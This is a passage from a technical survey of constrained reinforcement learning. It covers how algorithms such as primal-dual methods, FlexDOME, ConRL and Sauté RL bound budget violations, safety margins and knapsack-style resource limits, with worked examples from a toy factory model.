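A partial remedy is for the operator to pick the stopping episode at random in advance. A strong-violation bound of $C\sqrt{T}$ then means that the policy used in that episode overspends by at most $C/\sqrt{T}$ on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of an overspend above $10C/\sqrt{T}$ is at most 10%. Neither guarantee follows from a bound on weak violation.

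### Searching for the price before each episode

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, had already proved a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on strong violation for a primal-dual method, though their regret bound still allows cancellation. They use the linear model with $d$ known features and assume that rewards and costs are linear too.

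Before each episode, the algorithm sets the Lagrange multiplier to zero and computes a policy and its estimated resource use. It then raises the multiplier in tiny steps, recomputing the policy each time, until the estimated use fits the budget or the multiplier reaches $\sqrt{T}$. If the estimated use fits the budget, the policy can overspend only by the estimation error, as under the linear programme. If the multiplier reaches $\sqrt{T}$, the penalty for overspending by more than order $1/\sqrt{T}$ would exceed any reward gained from it. Neither case requires a Slater gap, so the method also works when no policy is strictly within budget.

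The difficulty is the number of steps. If a step is too large, the estimated cost may jump from over budget to far under it, and the policy wastes reward. A small change in price alters the policy on the last day of the episode, which alters the estimated values for the day before, and so on back to the first day. In the worst case the effect multiplies with every day. To rule out a jump, Ghosh and colleagues use a step of

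$$\frac{1}{d^{\,H-1}\,T^{1.5H}\,(\log|\mathcal A|)^H}.$$

The toy factory has one feature for each of its 30 state-action pairs. For a run of 10,000 episodes, a full search up to $\sqrt{T}$ would take about $10^{53}$ steps before a single episode.

In their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues used a much larger step. In runs of 300,000 episodes of 10 steps each, averaged over ten trials, their method found policies within the limit after about 150,000 episodes, and its strong violation stopped growing. Two older primal-dual methods continued to accumulate violation and earned slightly more reward. The search may therefore be usable in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran.

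### When only the last policy counts

The classical guarantees cover a mixture of training policies, but a company that trains a controller normally installs only the final policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that storing every policy in the mixture takes a lot of memory, and that a single policy drawn from it may violate the constraint badly.

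*Last-iterate* guarantees address this by bounding the overspend and the lost reward of the final policy. Müller and colleagues' proof provides one. The error in a late episode is of order $T^{-1/14}$, so getting a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and of the budget takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes. Tran and colleagues reduce this to $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for problems with finitely many states and actions. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this reduces the number of episodes from a hundred trillion to a million, ignoring constants.

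Most of the improvement comes from the price cap. Müller and colleagues' bound on the overspend contains a term in $1/\lambda_{\max}$, so they have to raise the cap as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. To keep $\tau\lambda_{\max}$ small as well, they need $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$, which makes the damping very weak. Tran and colleagues fix the cap at $2H\log(e|\mathcal A|)/\xi$ and show that the regularised problem's optimal price is strictly below it. The regularised optimum then overspends by at most $\tau$ times that price, as in the two-mode factory, so $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon$ is enough.

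Tran and colleagues also extend the guarantee to linear models and to more general function classes, where the bounds depend on the complexity of the class rather than the number of states. This requires a compact policy. After many mirror descent updates, a policy is proportional to the exponential of the sum of all past value estimates. A table can hold that sum in a small problem, but with millions of states the learner might have to store every past estimate. Tran and colleagues instead fit a policy with a fixed number of parameters after each update. They fit only the differences in value between actions, because adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

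The fit leaves an error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{act}}$, and more episodes do not remove its effect on the final policy, which is of order

$$\frac{H^{5/3}}{\xi^{1/3}}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{act}}^{1/3}.$$

With 7 steps and a gap of 1, a fitting error of only 0.001 allows an overspend of about 2.6 units per episode. Even with a perfect fit, the number of episodes in the linear case contains the factor $H^{16}/\xi^6$, or about $3\times10^{13}$ for the same problem. The rate also depends on the learner reusing all its earlier data. If it evaluates each policy only on fresh episodes, the exponent rises from 6 to 10. The known lower bound is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

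In an experiment with 15,000 policy updates on a small linear problem, Tran and colleagues found the same damping as Müller and colleagues did in simulation. They plot single runs because averaging can hide oscillations that are out of step with each other. In a separate comparison over 30 runs, fluctuations were also much smaller with regularisation.

### From dual descent to primal-dual

Lu and colleagues take a different approach to the last policy. They start with *dual descent*, which solves the priced problem almost completely before each change in the price. Without entropy, this method makes the two-mode factory jump between dirty and clean production. With entropy, the transition is still steep but continuous. Each price then has exactly one best policy, usually a random one, and ordinary gradient descent can settle the price.

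A fixed price therefore becomes usable at the end of training. In the two-mode factory with $\tau = 0.1$, a price of 1.327 gives a unique policy, with 54% dirty production. The price has to be accurate, though, since at 1.427 the share of dirty production would be only 6%. A smaller $\tau$ brings the policy closer to the true optimum but makes it even more sensitive to the price. Lu and colleagues account for this sensitivity in their bounds and add the quadratic term in the price, which speeds up convergence. Their method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors.

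They then take only one policy step per price, which turns dual descent into a primal-dual method. Entropy makes the best policy change continuously with the price, so if the price moves slowly, one step from the previous policy is enough to stay close to the best one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* found that, without entropy, updating the price slowly and the policy quickly left the policy jumping.

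The first version of this argument gives $\varepsilon^{-5}$. If the algorithm starts from an almost exact solution at the initial price, the rate improves to $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$. With $k$ policy steps per price, it is

$$\varepsilon^{-(2+3/2^k)},$$

so two steps give $\varepsilon^{-2.75}$ and three give about $\varepsilon^{-2.4}$. Most of the benefit of solving each priced problem fully thus comes from the first few steps. At the end, the algorithm freezes the price, runs a few more policy steps and returns the result.

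| Method | Environment | What the rate counts | Order | At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, constants aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised primal-dual, 2024 analysis | unknown | episodes | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Regularised primal-dual, 2026 analysis | unknown | episodes | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $10^6$ |
| Regularised primal-dual, 2024 analysis | known | policy updates | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | $10^{10}$ |
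| One policy step per price, 2026 | known | gradient evaluations | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 3,200 |
| Full solution at each price, 2026 | known | gradient evaluations | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |

The rates for known and unknown environments are not comparable. Lu and colleagues assume exact gradients in these results, so their counts leave out the episodes needed to estimate each gradient. They also study never-ending tasks with discounted rewards, whereas the episode counts for unknown environments are for tasks of fixed length.

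In their setting, Lu and colleagues drop an assumption behind many earlier last-iterate results, that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. A factory that always starts the week with working machines and normal stock would violate this assumption.

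## Tightening the budget on purpose: safety margins

At a regularisation strength of 0.1, the two-mode factory exceeds its emissions budget of 2.5 units by 0.13 units in every episode. Its manager can remove the excess by giving the algorithm a budget of about 2.37 instead. The Lagrange multiplier then settles at 4/3, and the factory runs in its dirty mode exactly half the time and emits the 2.5 units it is allowed.

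The difference between the two budgets is a *safety margin*. In episode $t$ the algorithm aims for $V_c^{\pi} \le B - \varepsilon_t$, while regret and violation are still measured against the true budget $B$. In an unknown environment the margin also has to allow for estimation errors. These errors shrink as the algorithm collects data, so the margin can shrink too.

### What a margin costs

Let $\bar\pi$ be the most frugal policy, with expected cost $B - \xi$. Suppose the factory draws lots before each episode, following $\bar\pi$ with probability $\varepsilon/\xi$ and the best budgeted policy $\pi^\star$ otherwise. Its expected cost is at most

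$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}\Big)B + \frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}(B-\xi) = B - \varepsilon,$$

so the mixture meets the tightened budget. Compared with $\pi^\star$, it gives up

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}\big(V_r^{\pi^\star} - V_r^{\bar\pi}\big) \le \frac{H\varepsilon}{\xi}$$

in reward per episode, if each step earns at most 1. The best policy for the tightened budget loses no more than this. The argument requires $\varepsilon \le \xi$, because no policy can meet a tighter budget than the most frugal one does.

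In the two-mode factory, clean production stays 1.5 under the carbon budget and earns 2 less than the best mixture, so a margin of 0.15 lowers the reward by 0.2 per episode. This loss equals the margin times the optimal multiplier, $\lambda^\star = 4/3$. In general, a margin of $\varepsilon$ lowers the best achievable reward by at least $\lambda^\star\varepsilon$, because that reward is a concave function of the budget.

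A constant margin therefore causes regret proportional to $T$. If the margins shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, they add up to about $2\sqrt T$ and cause regret of order $H\sqrt T/\xi$.

### Covering the errors in total

Liu and colleagues use such a schedule in OptPess-PrimalDual, the algorithm behind their constant bound on weak violation. The margin is

$$\varepsilon_t = 5H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|}\;\frac{\ell_t+1}{\sqrt{t\,\ell_t}}, \qquad \ell_t = \log(t/\delta'),$$

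where $\delta'$ is a small constant that depends on the permitted failure probability and the size of the problem. The cost estimates themselves stay optimistic, so all the caution comes from the margin.

As in the queue method of Qiu and colleagues, the algorithm keeps a backlog of estimated overspends, but it adds the margin each time:

$$Q_{t+1} = \big[\,Q_t + \hat V_c^{\pi_t} + \varepsilon_t - B\,\big]_+ .$$

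It then finds a best policy at the price $Q_t/(\xi H\sqrt t)$, where $\xi$ is the distance between the budget and the known expected cost of some strictly safe policy. Adding up the backlog over all episodes gives

$$W(T) \le \sum_{t=1}^T \big(V_c^{\pi_t} - \hat V_c^{\pi_t}\big) + Q_{T+1} - \sum_{t=1}^T \varepsilon_t .$$

Apart from terms that grow more slowly, the estimation errors in the first sum total at most $8H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|T\log(T/\delta')}$, and the backlog is at most $8H^2\sqrt T$. The margins total at least $10H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|T\log(T/\delta')}$ minus a constant. With two or more states and actions, the margins exceed the other two terms combined once $T$ is large enough, leaving only a constant violation. Reward regret stays at order $\sqrt T$, but the margin adds a factor of $H/\xi$.

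This comparison of sums does not limit the violation in any single episode. In the two-mode factory with known emissions, a price step of 0.2 and a margin of $1/\sqrt t$, the algorithm runs a best policy at each price, as OptPess-PrimalDual does, so it still switches between fully dirty and fully clean production. After 10,000 episodes it is about 190 units under budget in total. But it has run dirty in about 4,940 of them, exceeding the budget by 1.5 units each time, so its strong violation is about 7,400 units, compared with about 7,500 without a margin.

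The constant can also be very large. For the toy factory with 10 states, 3 actions and 7 steps, at a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives a first margin of about 53,000 units, although an episode can use at most 7. If the gap is 1 unit, the margin takes about 28 billion episodes to fall below half the gap. Until some policy can meet the tightened budget, the algorithm can still compute a best policy at every price, but the backlog keeps growing. The violation bound allows the largest possible overspend in each of those episodes.

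Liu and colleagues' zero-violation result for learners that know a strictly safe policy comes from a second algorithm, OptPess-LP, and also covers strong violation. OptPess-LP adds a bonus to each measured cost instead of subtracting one, which gives every policy its own margin. The margin is larger for policies that rely on little-tested actions. The learner runs only the known safe policy until that policy's cautious cost estimate falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. From then on, a linear programme picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose cautious cost estimate is within budget.

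Being cautious about resource use can rule out the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ while data are scarce. To keep the learner exploring, Liu and colleagues multiply the usual reward bonus by $1 + 4H/\xi$, which equals 29 when there are $H = 7$ steps and the gap $\xi$ is 1. The method must also solve a new linear programme before every episode.

### Covering the errors in every late episode

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, which achieves similar protection with a multiplier and without a known safe policy. FlexDOME combines a margin with the regularised updates of Müller and colleagues, so the policy settles instead of switching back and forth. But it needs the Slater gap $\xi$ as an input to set the margin and the cap on the multiplier, $4H/\xi$.

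Let $\Phi_t$ measure the distance of the current policy and price from the optimum of the regularised, tightened problem. Once the margin is small enough, the overspend in episode $t$ is at most

$$\Big[\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t} + \frac{4H}{\xi}\tau_t - \varepsilon_t\,\Big]_+ ,$$

and the lost reward is at most $H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t} + \tau_t H\log|\mathcal A| + H\varepsilon_t/\xi$. The margin lowers the first bound and raises the second.

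Zuo and colleagues let the step size shrink as $\eta_t = t^{-5/6}$ and the regularisation as $\tau_t = t^{-1/6}$. The overspend before subtracting the margin then has four parts, which shrink at different rates.

| Source of error | Size in episode $t$ |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| Finite step size | $t^{-1/3}$ |
| Estimates of the environment | $t^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms |
| Regularisation | $t^{-1/6}$ |

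Damping removes a fraction $\eta_t\tau_t = 1/t$ of $\Phi_t$ in each episode. The part of $\Phi_t$ left over from the starting point therefore falls like $1/t$, and its contribution to the overspend, which depends on the square root, falls like $t^{-1/2}$. If $\eta_t\tau_t$ shrank faster than $1/t$, the total damping over all episodes would be finite and the effect of the starting point would never disappear.

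The finite steps add an amount of order $\eta_t^2$ to $\Phi_t$ in each episode. This balances the damping when $\Phi_t$ is of order $\eta_t/\tau_t = t^{-2/3}$, so the overspend from this source is of order $t^{-1/3}$. Estimation errors average about $t^{-1/2}$ per episode and add $\eta_t t^{-1/2}$ to $\Phi_t$. They balance the damping when $\Phi_t$ is of order $t^{-1/2}/\tau_t = t^{-1/3}$, which gives an overspend of order $t^{-1/6}$. The regularisation contributes $\tau_t$ times the price, as it did in the two-mode factory.

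The exponent $1/6$ balances the last two sources of error. With $\tau_t = t^{-a}$, the regularisation error is of order $t^{-a}$ and the estimation error is of order $t^{-(1/4-a/2)}$. A larger $a$ reduces the regularisation error but weakens the damping that controls the estimation error. The two orders are equal at $a = 1/6$.

The margin must not shrink faster than the slowest of these errors, so it also shrinks as $t^{-1/6}$, with a logarithmic factor and a constant large enough to keep the margin above the sum of all four. From some episode on, the bracket is therefore always zero. Only a fixed number of early episodes can overspend in expectation, so the bound on strong violation is $\tilde O(1)$, constant up to logarithmic factors.

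This reduces the reward. Adding up $t^{-1/6}$ over $T$ episodes gives about $1.2\,T^{5/6}$, so strong regret is of order $T^{5/6}$. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 units over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 under CPD-PO's $\sqrt T$ bound. CPD-PO's strong violation also grows like $\sqrt T$. According to Zuo and colleagues, changing the schedules cannot bring the regret down to $\sqrt T$ within this framework.

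### How long the constant takes to become useful

The per-episode bound applies only once the margin is below half the Slater gap $\xi$. A margin of $c\,t^{-1/6}$ reaches that level after $(2c/\xi)^6$ episodes, which is a million when $\xi = 0.2$ and $c = 1$. The proof bounds the overspend in each of these episodes by $H$ and includes the total in the constant. For a 7-step task, the constant is about 7 million units, and the theorem gives no protection to an operator who plans fewer than a million episodes. Halving $\xi$ or doubling $c$ multiplies the number of episodes before the bound applies by 64.

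Actual overspending in this phase may be much lower, since an unattainable budget drives the dual variable up and pushes the policy towards actions that use fewer resources. But the theorem doesn't bound the overspending.

The value $c = 1$ is also far too favourable. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. Each action earns a reward of 0 or 1 and uses the same amount of the resource. The budget lies halfway between the lowest achievable use and the maximum of 5, so the gap is at most 2.5. With a gap of 2.5 and their failure probability of 10%, the theoretical margin is still about 4,900 units in the final episode, number 80,000. It would fall below half the gap after roughly $10^{27}$ episodes.

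They therefore multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ and the exploration bonus by $10^{-3}$. At the end of the run, the scaled margin is about 0.05 units, but the theorem's allowance for regularisation alone is 1.2 units, so the margin is too small for the proof to apply. The plots show how a tuned algorithm behaves, and a different scale would have given different curves. In their sensitivity analysis, larger margins reduced violation and increased regret.

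With these settings, FlexDOME's overspend per episode, averaged over five random seeds, stayed near zero, and its strong violation levelled off. The plain primal-dual method and the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. When the budget was fixed and known, FlexDOME had somewhat higher reward regret than Kitamura and colleagues' method. Removing the regularisation brought back large oscillations, which supports the claim that a margin works only if the policy is stable.

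However, the test problem is easier than it looks because FlexDOME starts close to the optimum. Reward and resource use are identical, so any policy that uses exactly the budget is optimal, and each unused unit is a unit of lost reward. FlexDOME starts by choosing actions uniformly at random, which earns and uses about 2.5 units on average, only slightly less than the budget. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether an algorithm can avoid swinging away from a good policy, and provides little evidence of how well it would find one while staying within budget.

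### Allowing a small violation, or none

A company that trains its controller in a simulator may accept budget violations during training if the policy it installs stays within the budget. In this setting, researchers count how many samples or episodes an algorithm needs to return a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable under the budget. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the returned policy may also exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, while under *strict feasibility* it must not exceed the budget at all.

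Tightening the budget by a margin can turn a guarantee of small constraint violation into a guarantee of zero violation. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses a margin for a learner that can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state. Its method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward with zero violation, while the best earlier method needed $1/\varepsilon^5$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ignoring constants, this reduces 100,000 samples to 100.

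Their guarantee covers the expected cost averaged over possible training runs, so a single run can still return a policy that exceeds the budget. They illustrate the method with a simulated queue that holds up to five customers, with limits on service and arrivals. Averaged over 200 runs, the policies trained with a margin ended strictly within both limits and earned about as much reward as those trained without one.

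For learners that have to collect data by running whole episodes, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* puts a price on the difference between the two standards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the required numbers of episodes are

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^5}{\varepsilon^2\xi^2}.$$

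The extra factor of $H^2/\xi^2$ arises because a safety margin reduces reward. To lose no more than $\varepsilon/2$ in reward, the learner can use a margin of at most $\xi\varepsilon/(2H)$. Its estimates of resource use must then be accurate to within that margin, and the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. In the relaxed case, the algorithm loosens the budget by $\varepsilon/2$ instead, so the number of episodes does not depend on the Slater gap $\xi$.

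For the toy factory and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the relaxed formula gives about a million episodes. The strict formula gives 50 million if the gap is 1 unit and 1.3 billion if the gap is 0.2. Better algorithms cannot remove this difference, because both rates match known lower bounds. The relaxed rate is also the best possible for ordinary reinforcement learning, so a budget with a small tolerance makes learning essentially no harder.

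The strict guarantee covers a mixture of all the policies used in training, so one policy's underspending can cancel out another's overspending. It does not guarantee zero violation for an operator who pays for emissions during training.

One version of FlexDOME covers only the final policy. It uses a fixed margin and a fixed regularisation strength, both of order $\varepsilon$, and a step size of order $\varepsilon^3$. After about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates, the policy loses reward of order $\varepsilon$ and stays within the budget. The proof assumes a known environment, so the number of updates excludes the episodes needed to learn it.

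In the available bounds, the gap between relaxed and strict feasibility grows with the number of budgets $I$. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, study never-ending tasks with a simulator and a discount factor $\gamma$. Their bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to $I$ under relaxed feasibility and to $I^3$ under strict feasibility. Going from one budget to three therefore multiplies the relaxed bound by 3 and the strict bound by 27.

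Buckley and colleagues do not prove that the cubic growth is necessary. As they restate it, the bound of Bai and colleagues grows only linearly in $I$ under strict feasibility, but it scales with $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, while the cubic bound scales with $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the cubic bound is smaller for fewer than ten budgets, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The cubic bound also holds with high probability for a single run, which matters to a company that trains only once.

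## Budgets that stop the process when they are spent

Safety margins help keep expected consumption within a limit, but actual consumption is what drains a fuel tank, a carbon permit or an advertising account. The two-mode factory has a budget of 2.5 units per episode, and its best policy is to emit either 4 units or 1 with equal probability. Over 100 episodes, its expected emissions equal its budget of 250 units, but its actual emissions exceed 250 in 46% of runs. Over 10,000 episodes, the share of runs that exceed the budget is close to 50%. Any policy whose expected consumption equals its budget has this problem if actual consumption is as likely to be above the expected value as below it.

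Chance alone matters little in a long process. The standard deviation of total emissions is 15 units over 100 episodes (6% of the budget) and 150 units over 10,000 (0.6%). If the factory has to close once its permit is used up, it loses about 2.4 episodes out of 100 on average, or 24 out of 10,000. A factory that keeps count loses none, because running dirty in every second episode uses exactly 250 units over 100 episodes and earns the same 800. Learning is a harder problem, because the learner uses up part of the budget finding out which actions are worth the resources they use, and can't recover it.

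### A game between actions and resource prices

Badanidiyuru and colleagues introduced the basic model, *bandits with knapsacks*, in 2013. In each of at most $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of $K$ actions, then observes the reward and how much of each resource was used. There is no state, so a choice affects later rounds only through the remaining budget. The process ends when a resource runs out. In a shop with limited stock, for example, the actions are prices. If a customer accepts price $p$, the shop earns $p$ and uses one item. If the customer declines, only a round is used.

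The action with the highest reward per episode can be a poor choice. With a budget of 250 units of carbon for 100 episodes, a factory that always runs dirty earns 620 and has to stop after 62 episodes, while one that always runs clean earns 600 and leaves 150 units unused. Alternating between the two earns 800. With unlimited time, clean production would be best, since it earns 6 per unit of carbon and dirty production earns only 2.5. The learner therefore has to find a mixture of actions that suits both the budget and the time limit.

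Immorlica and colleagues find this mixture by playing a repeated game. One player picks an action $a$, the other picks a resource $i$, and the first player receives

$$r(a) + 1 - \frac{T}{B}\,c_i(a)$$

from the second, after rescaling all budgets to the same size $B$. Time counts as a resource too. Every round uses $B/T$ of it, so the payoff is simply $r(a)$ when the second player picks time. When the second player picks carbon, the payoff falls with the action's emissions. The probability of picking carbon, multiplied by $T/B$, is therefore a carbon price.

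For the two-mode factory, with profits and emissions rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Action | Against carbon | Against time |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty production | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Clean production | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Skip the round | 1.0 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the first player mixes dirty and clean production equally and the second picks carbon one third of the time. In the original units, this gives the familiar price of 4/3 and a profit of 8. Skipping a round uses no carbon, so the Slater gap is the whole per-round budget, which caps the price at $T/B$.

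Neither player knows the payoffs in advance, so each uses an online learning method that does almost as well as its best fixed choice. This is enough to rule out a costly early stop. Suppose carbon runs out in round $\tau$. The payoffs against carbon up to then add up to the total reward plus $\tau$, minus $T/B$ times the carbon used. At least $B$ units are gone, so this sum is at most the total reward plus $\tau - T$. But the learning guarantees keep the average payoff against every resource close to the value $v$ of the game. Hence

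$$\text{total reward} \;\ge\; v\tau + (T-\tau) - \text{error} \;\ge\; vT - \text{error},$$

because $v$ is at most 1. If the learner runs out early, it has already earned almost as much as the best mixture would earn in all $T$ rounds.

As long as outcomes come from a fixed distribution, the error is of order $(T/B)\sqrt{TK}$, up to logarithms. The comparison is with the best algorithm that knows the distribution. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000, the bound allows a loss of about 630, ignoring constants. With a budget of 100 it allows 31,600, which is more than anyone could earn. Other algorithms achieve the best possible rate,

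$$\sqrt{K\cdot\mathrm{OPT}} + \mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{K/B},$$

where OPT is the optimal total reward. If OPT is also 100 in the second case, this allows a loss of about 63. If conditions can change arbitrarily, a learner can in general guarantee only a fraction of the optimum.

These theorems concern the reward. Only the stopping rule keeps consumption within the budget. To ensure that consumption never exceeds the budget, the rule must stop the process while one unit is left, because a single round can use that much.

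### Holding back part of the budget

Brantley and colleagues bring the knapsack budget to tasks with states, with one total for all $T$ episodes of $H$ steps. The learner may also skip an episode, which earns nothing and uses nothing. Before every episode, their algorithm ConRL solves a linear programme with optimistic estimates, much as OptCMDP-bonus does, but it plans for an expected cost of only

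$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{B}{T}.$$

The held-back share $\varepsilon$ leaves room for learning error. Suppose that, when learning with a budget that applies only in expectation, the total error is at most $E_T$ with high probability. Total consumption is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)B + E_T$, and setting $\varepsilon = E_T/B$ makes this bound equal $B$. The budget must be larger than $E_T$ for this to work. With several resources, the smallest budget determines $\varepsilon$.

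By the same argument as for a safety margin, with skipped episodes as the frugal policy, the reserve costs at most $\varepsilon H$ in reward per episode. Learning errors add $E_T/T$. The budget is at most $TH$ (otherwise it would not constrain anything), so the average loss per episode is at most

$$\frac{2H E_T}{B}.$$

Suppose an episode has 7 steps, the budget is 3.5 units per episode and the learning error is $10\sqrt{T}$.

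| Episodes | Total budget | Learning error $E_T$ | Share held back | Bound on lost reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 350 | 100 | 29% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500,000 | 10,000 | 0.29% | 0.04 |

Assuming a constant of 10 is optimistic. For the toy factory with 10 states and 3 actions, including the proof's numerical factors and logarithms makes $E_T$ about 47 million units after 10,000 episodes, although the factory can use at most 70,000 in that time. With 3.5 units allowed per episode, the total budget exceeds $E_T$ only after more than 90 billion episodes. An operator would have to choose a much smaller reserve by experiment and give up the guarantee.

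The knapsack theorem concerns actual consumption, which can by chance exceed the expected consumption that the learning bound covers. With high probability, the excess is only of order $H\sqrt{T}$, which is tiny next to the proven $E_T$. An operator who shrinks the reserve would have to allow for this excess separately.

A dual variable alone does not provide this protection. A primal-dual method with a weak-violation bound of $C\sqrt{T}$ keeps total expected consumption below $B + C\sqrt{T}$, but a hard-stop budget ends the process once consumption reaches $B$. The same reserve should work for a primal-dual method with a high-probability bound on weak violation, though Brantley and colleagues prove their result only for exact planning.

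The guarantee also holds against controllers that adapt to the remaining budget. Averaging such a controller's state-action visits over all episodes gives a fixed policy with the same average reward and consumption. The best fixed policy with an expected consumption of $B/T$ therefore achieves at least as much average reward as any controller that never exceeds the total budget.

A minimum budget may be unavoidable when the best action depends on the situation. For bandit problems with $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, where the learner sees a context before each choice, Badanidiyuru and colleagues showed in 2014 that the loss cannot always be small relative to the optimum if the budget is at most $\sqrt{KT}/2$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is 158 units. ConRL's budget condition also grows with the square root of $T$.

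Brantley and colleagues did not run experiments on the knapsack version, for which they knew of no benchmark. They tested ConRL on two grid worlds with a budget on expected cost per episode. In one, a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks; in the other, an agent must push a box to a goal while keeping it out of corners. Each episode has 30 steps, and a random action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time. Over ten runs, ConRL found good policies within the budget after far fewer episodes than two earlier methods that adjust weights on reward and cost, and it incurred much less total cost.

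In these tests, ConRL used a multiplier instead of a linear programme, and adjusted it within its estimated model for ten iterations per planning call before acting in the real environment. Overshooting in the model uses computing time but none of the budgeted resource, whereas the usual primal-dual method consumes the real resource every time the multiplier swings. The comparison therefore supports careful exploration and planning in a model, but provides little evidence about the reserve.

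### When every run has its own limit

Stopping keeps a total within budget but doesn't help an electric car that has to reach a charger. Brantley and colleagues study budgets like a fleet owner's monthly energy allowance, where several frugal trips can make up for a wasteful one. A car's battery, however, has to last for each trip. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies this second case and requires the limits to hold within each episode with probability one.

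For such limits, the controller generally has to remember what it has spent. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. An agent can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With a damage limit of 3, it should go left three times and then right. A policy without memory chooses left with the same probability every time, so unless that probability is zero, it might go left a fourth time. The only safe policy without memory goes right at once and earns the least. If the limit applied only to expected damage, the agent could go left with probability 3/4 each time. It would then cause 3 units of damage on average and exceed 3 in 32% of runs.

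The remedy is to make the remaining budget $k$ part of the state. Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest budget $k_\star(s,a)$ that makes an action safe:

$$k_\star(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_\star(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum covers every next state that can occur, and $d$ is 1 if the move can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts at zero and repeats the update until the values stop changing. The controller may then use any action with $k_\star(s,a) \le k$, and it can choose among these actions by reward alone.

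This formula does not depend on probabilities. If a shortcut is almost always harmless but once in a million trips leads to a place that takes 3 units to leave, an agent needs a budget of 3 to use it. An agent with 2 units left must take another road. A learner must therefore know which outcomes are possible, and no amount of data without a rare outcome can prove that it cannot happen.

The main drawback is the larger state space. For the toy factory with 10 states, a budget of 3.5 units in steps of 0.1 has 36 levels, which gives 360 combined states. Three such budgets give about 467,000. The furnaces work the same way however much of the permit remains, so a learner doesn't have to study them again at every budget level. This suits the *factored* models of Chen and colleagues, in which parts of the state evolve separately, like machines on a production line that affect only their neighbours.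 They prove a regret bound for their version of the problem that is of nearly optimal order in the numbers of steps, states and actions.

Finely graded costs make an exact solution hard in principle, because the problem includes as a special case the NP-hard knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Each step offers one item, and taking it earns its value and reduces the budget by its weight. If the limit applied only in expectation, the controller could take an item with some probability, and a linear programme would solve the problem. When the limit must hold in every run, a coarser cost scale helps. Rounding each cost up to the next 0.1 ensures that recorded spending is never below actual spending, and wastes less than 0.7 units of budget in a 7-step episode.

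*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to neural-network policies. It adds the remaining budget to the controller's inputs and replaces the usual task cost with a penalty $n$ at every step after the budget has run out. Any standard learning algorithm can then train the policy. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy of finite cost stays within the budget with probability one. With a finite penalty, a policy may run a small risk of exceeding the budget in return for a better result. Very large penalties caused numerical problems. In one task, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again.

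Sootla and colleagues trained five policies per method with different random seeds and tested them on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, their method kept every test run within the limit with each of three learning algorithms, while methods that control average cost exceeded it in some runs. On harder robot navigation tasks, a few runs of their method exceeded the limit. Even 500 runs within the limit would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%, so the tests cannot establish safety with probability one.

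An average can mislead even in a deterministic environment. In a balancing task with two linked pendulums, the average-cost methods learned to exceed the budget from some starting positions and stay under it from others. Tracking the budget also made the policies more flexible. After training with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, one policy could follow whatever limit the user set at the start of a run. Policies can still exceed the budget during training, a problem that Sootla and colleagues leave open.

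### Budgets that refill

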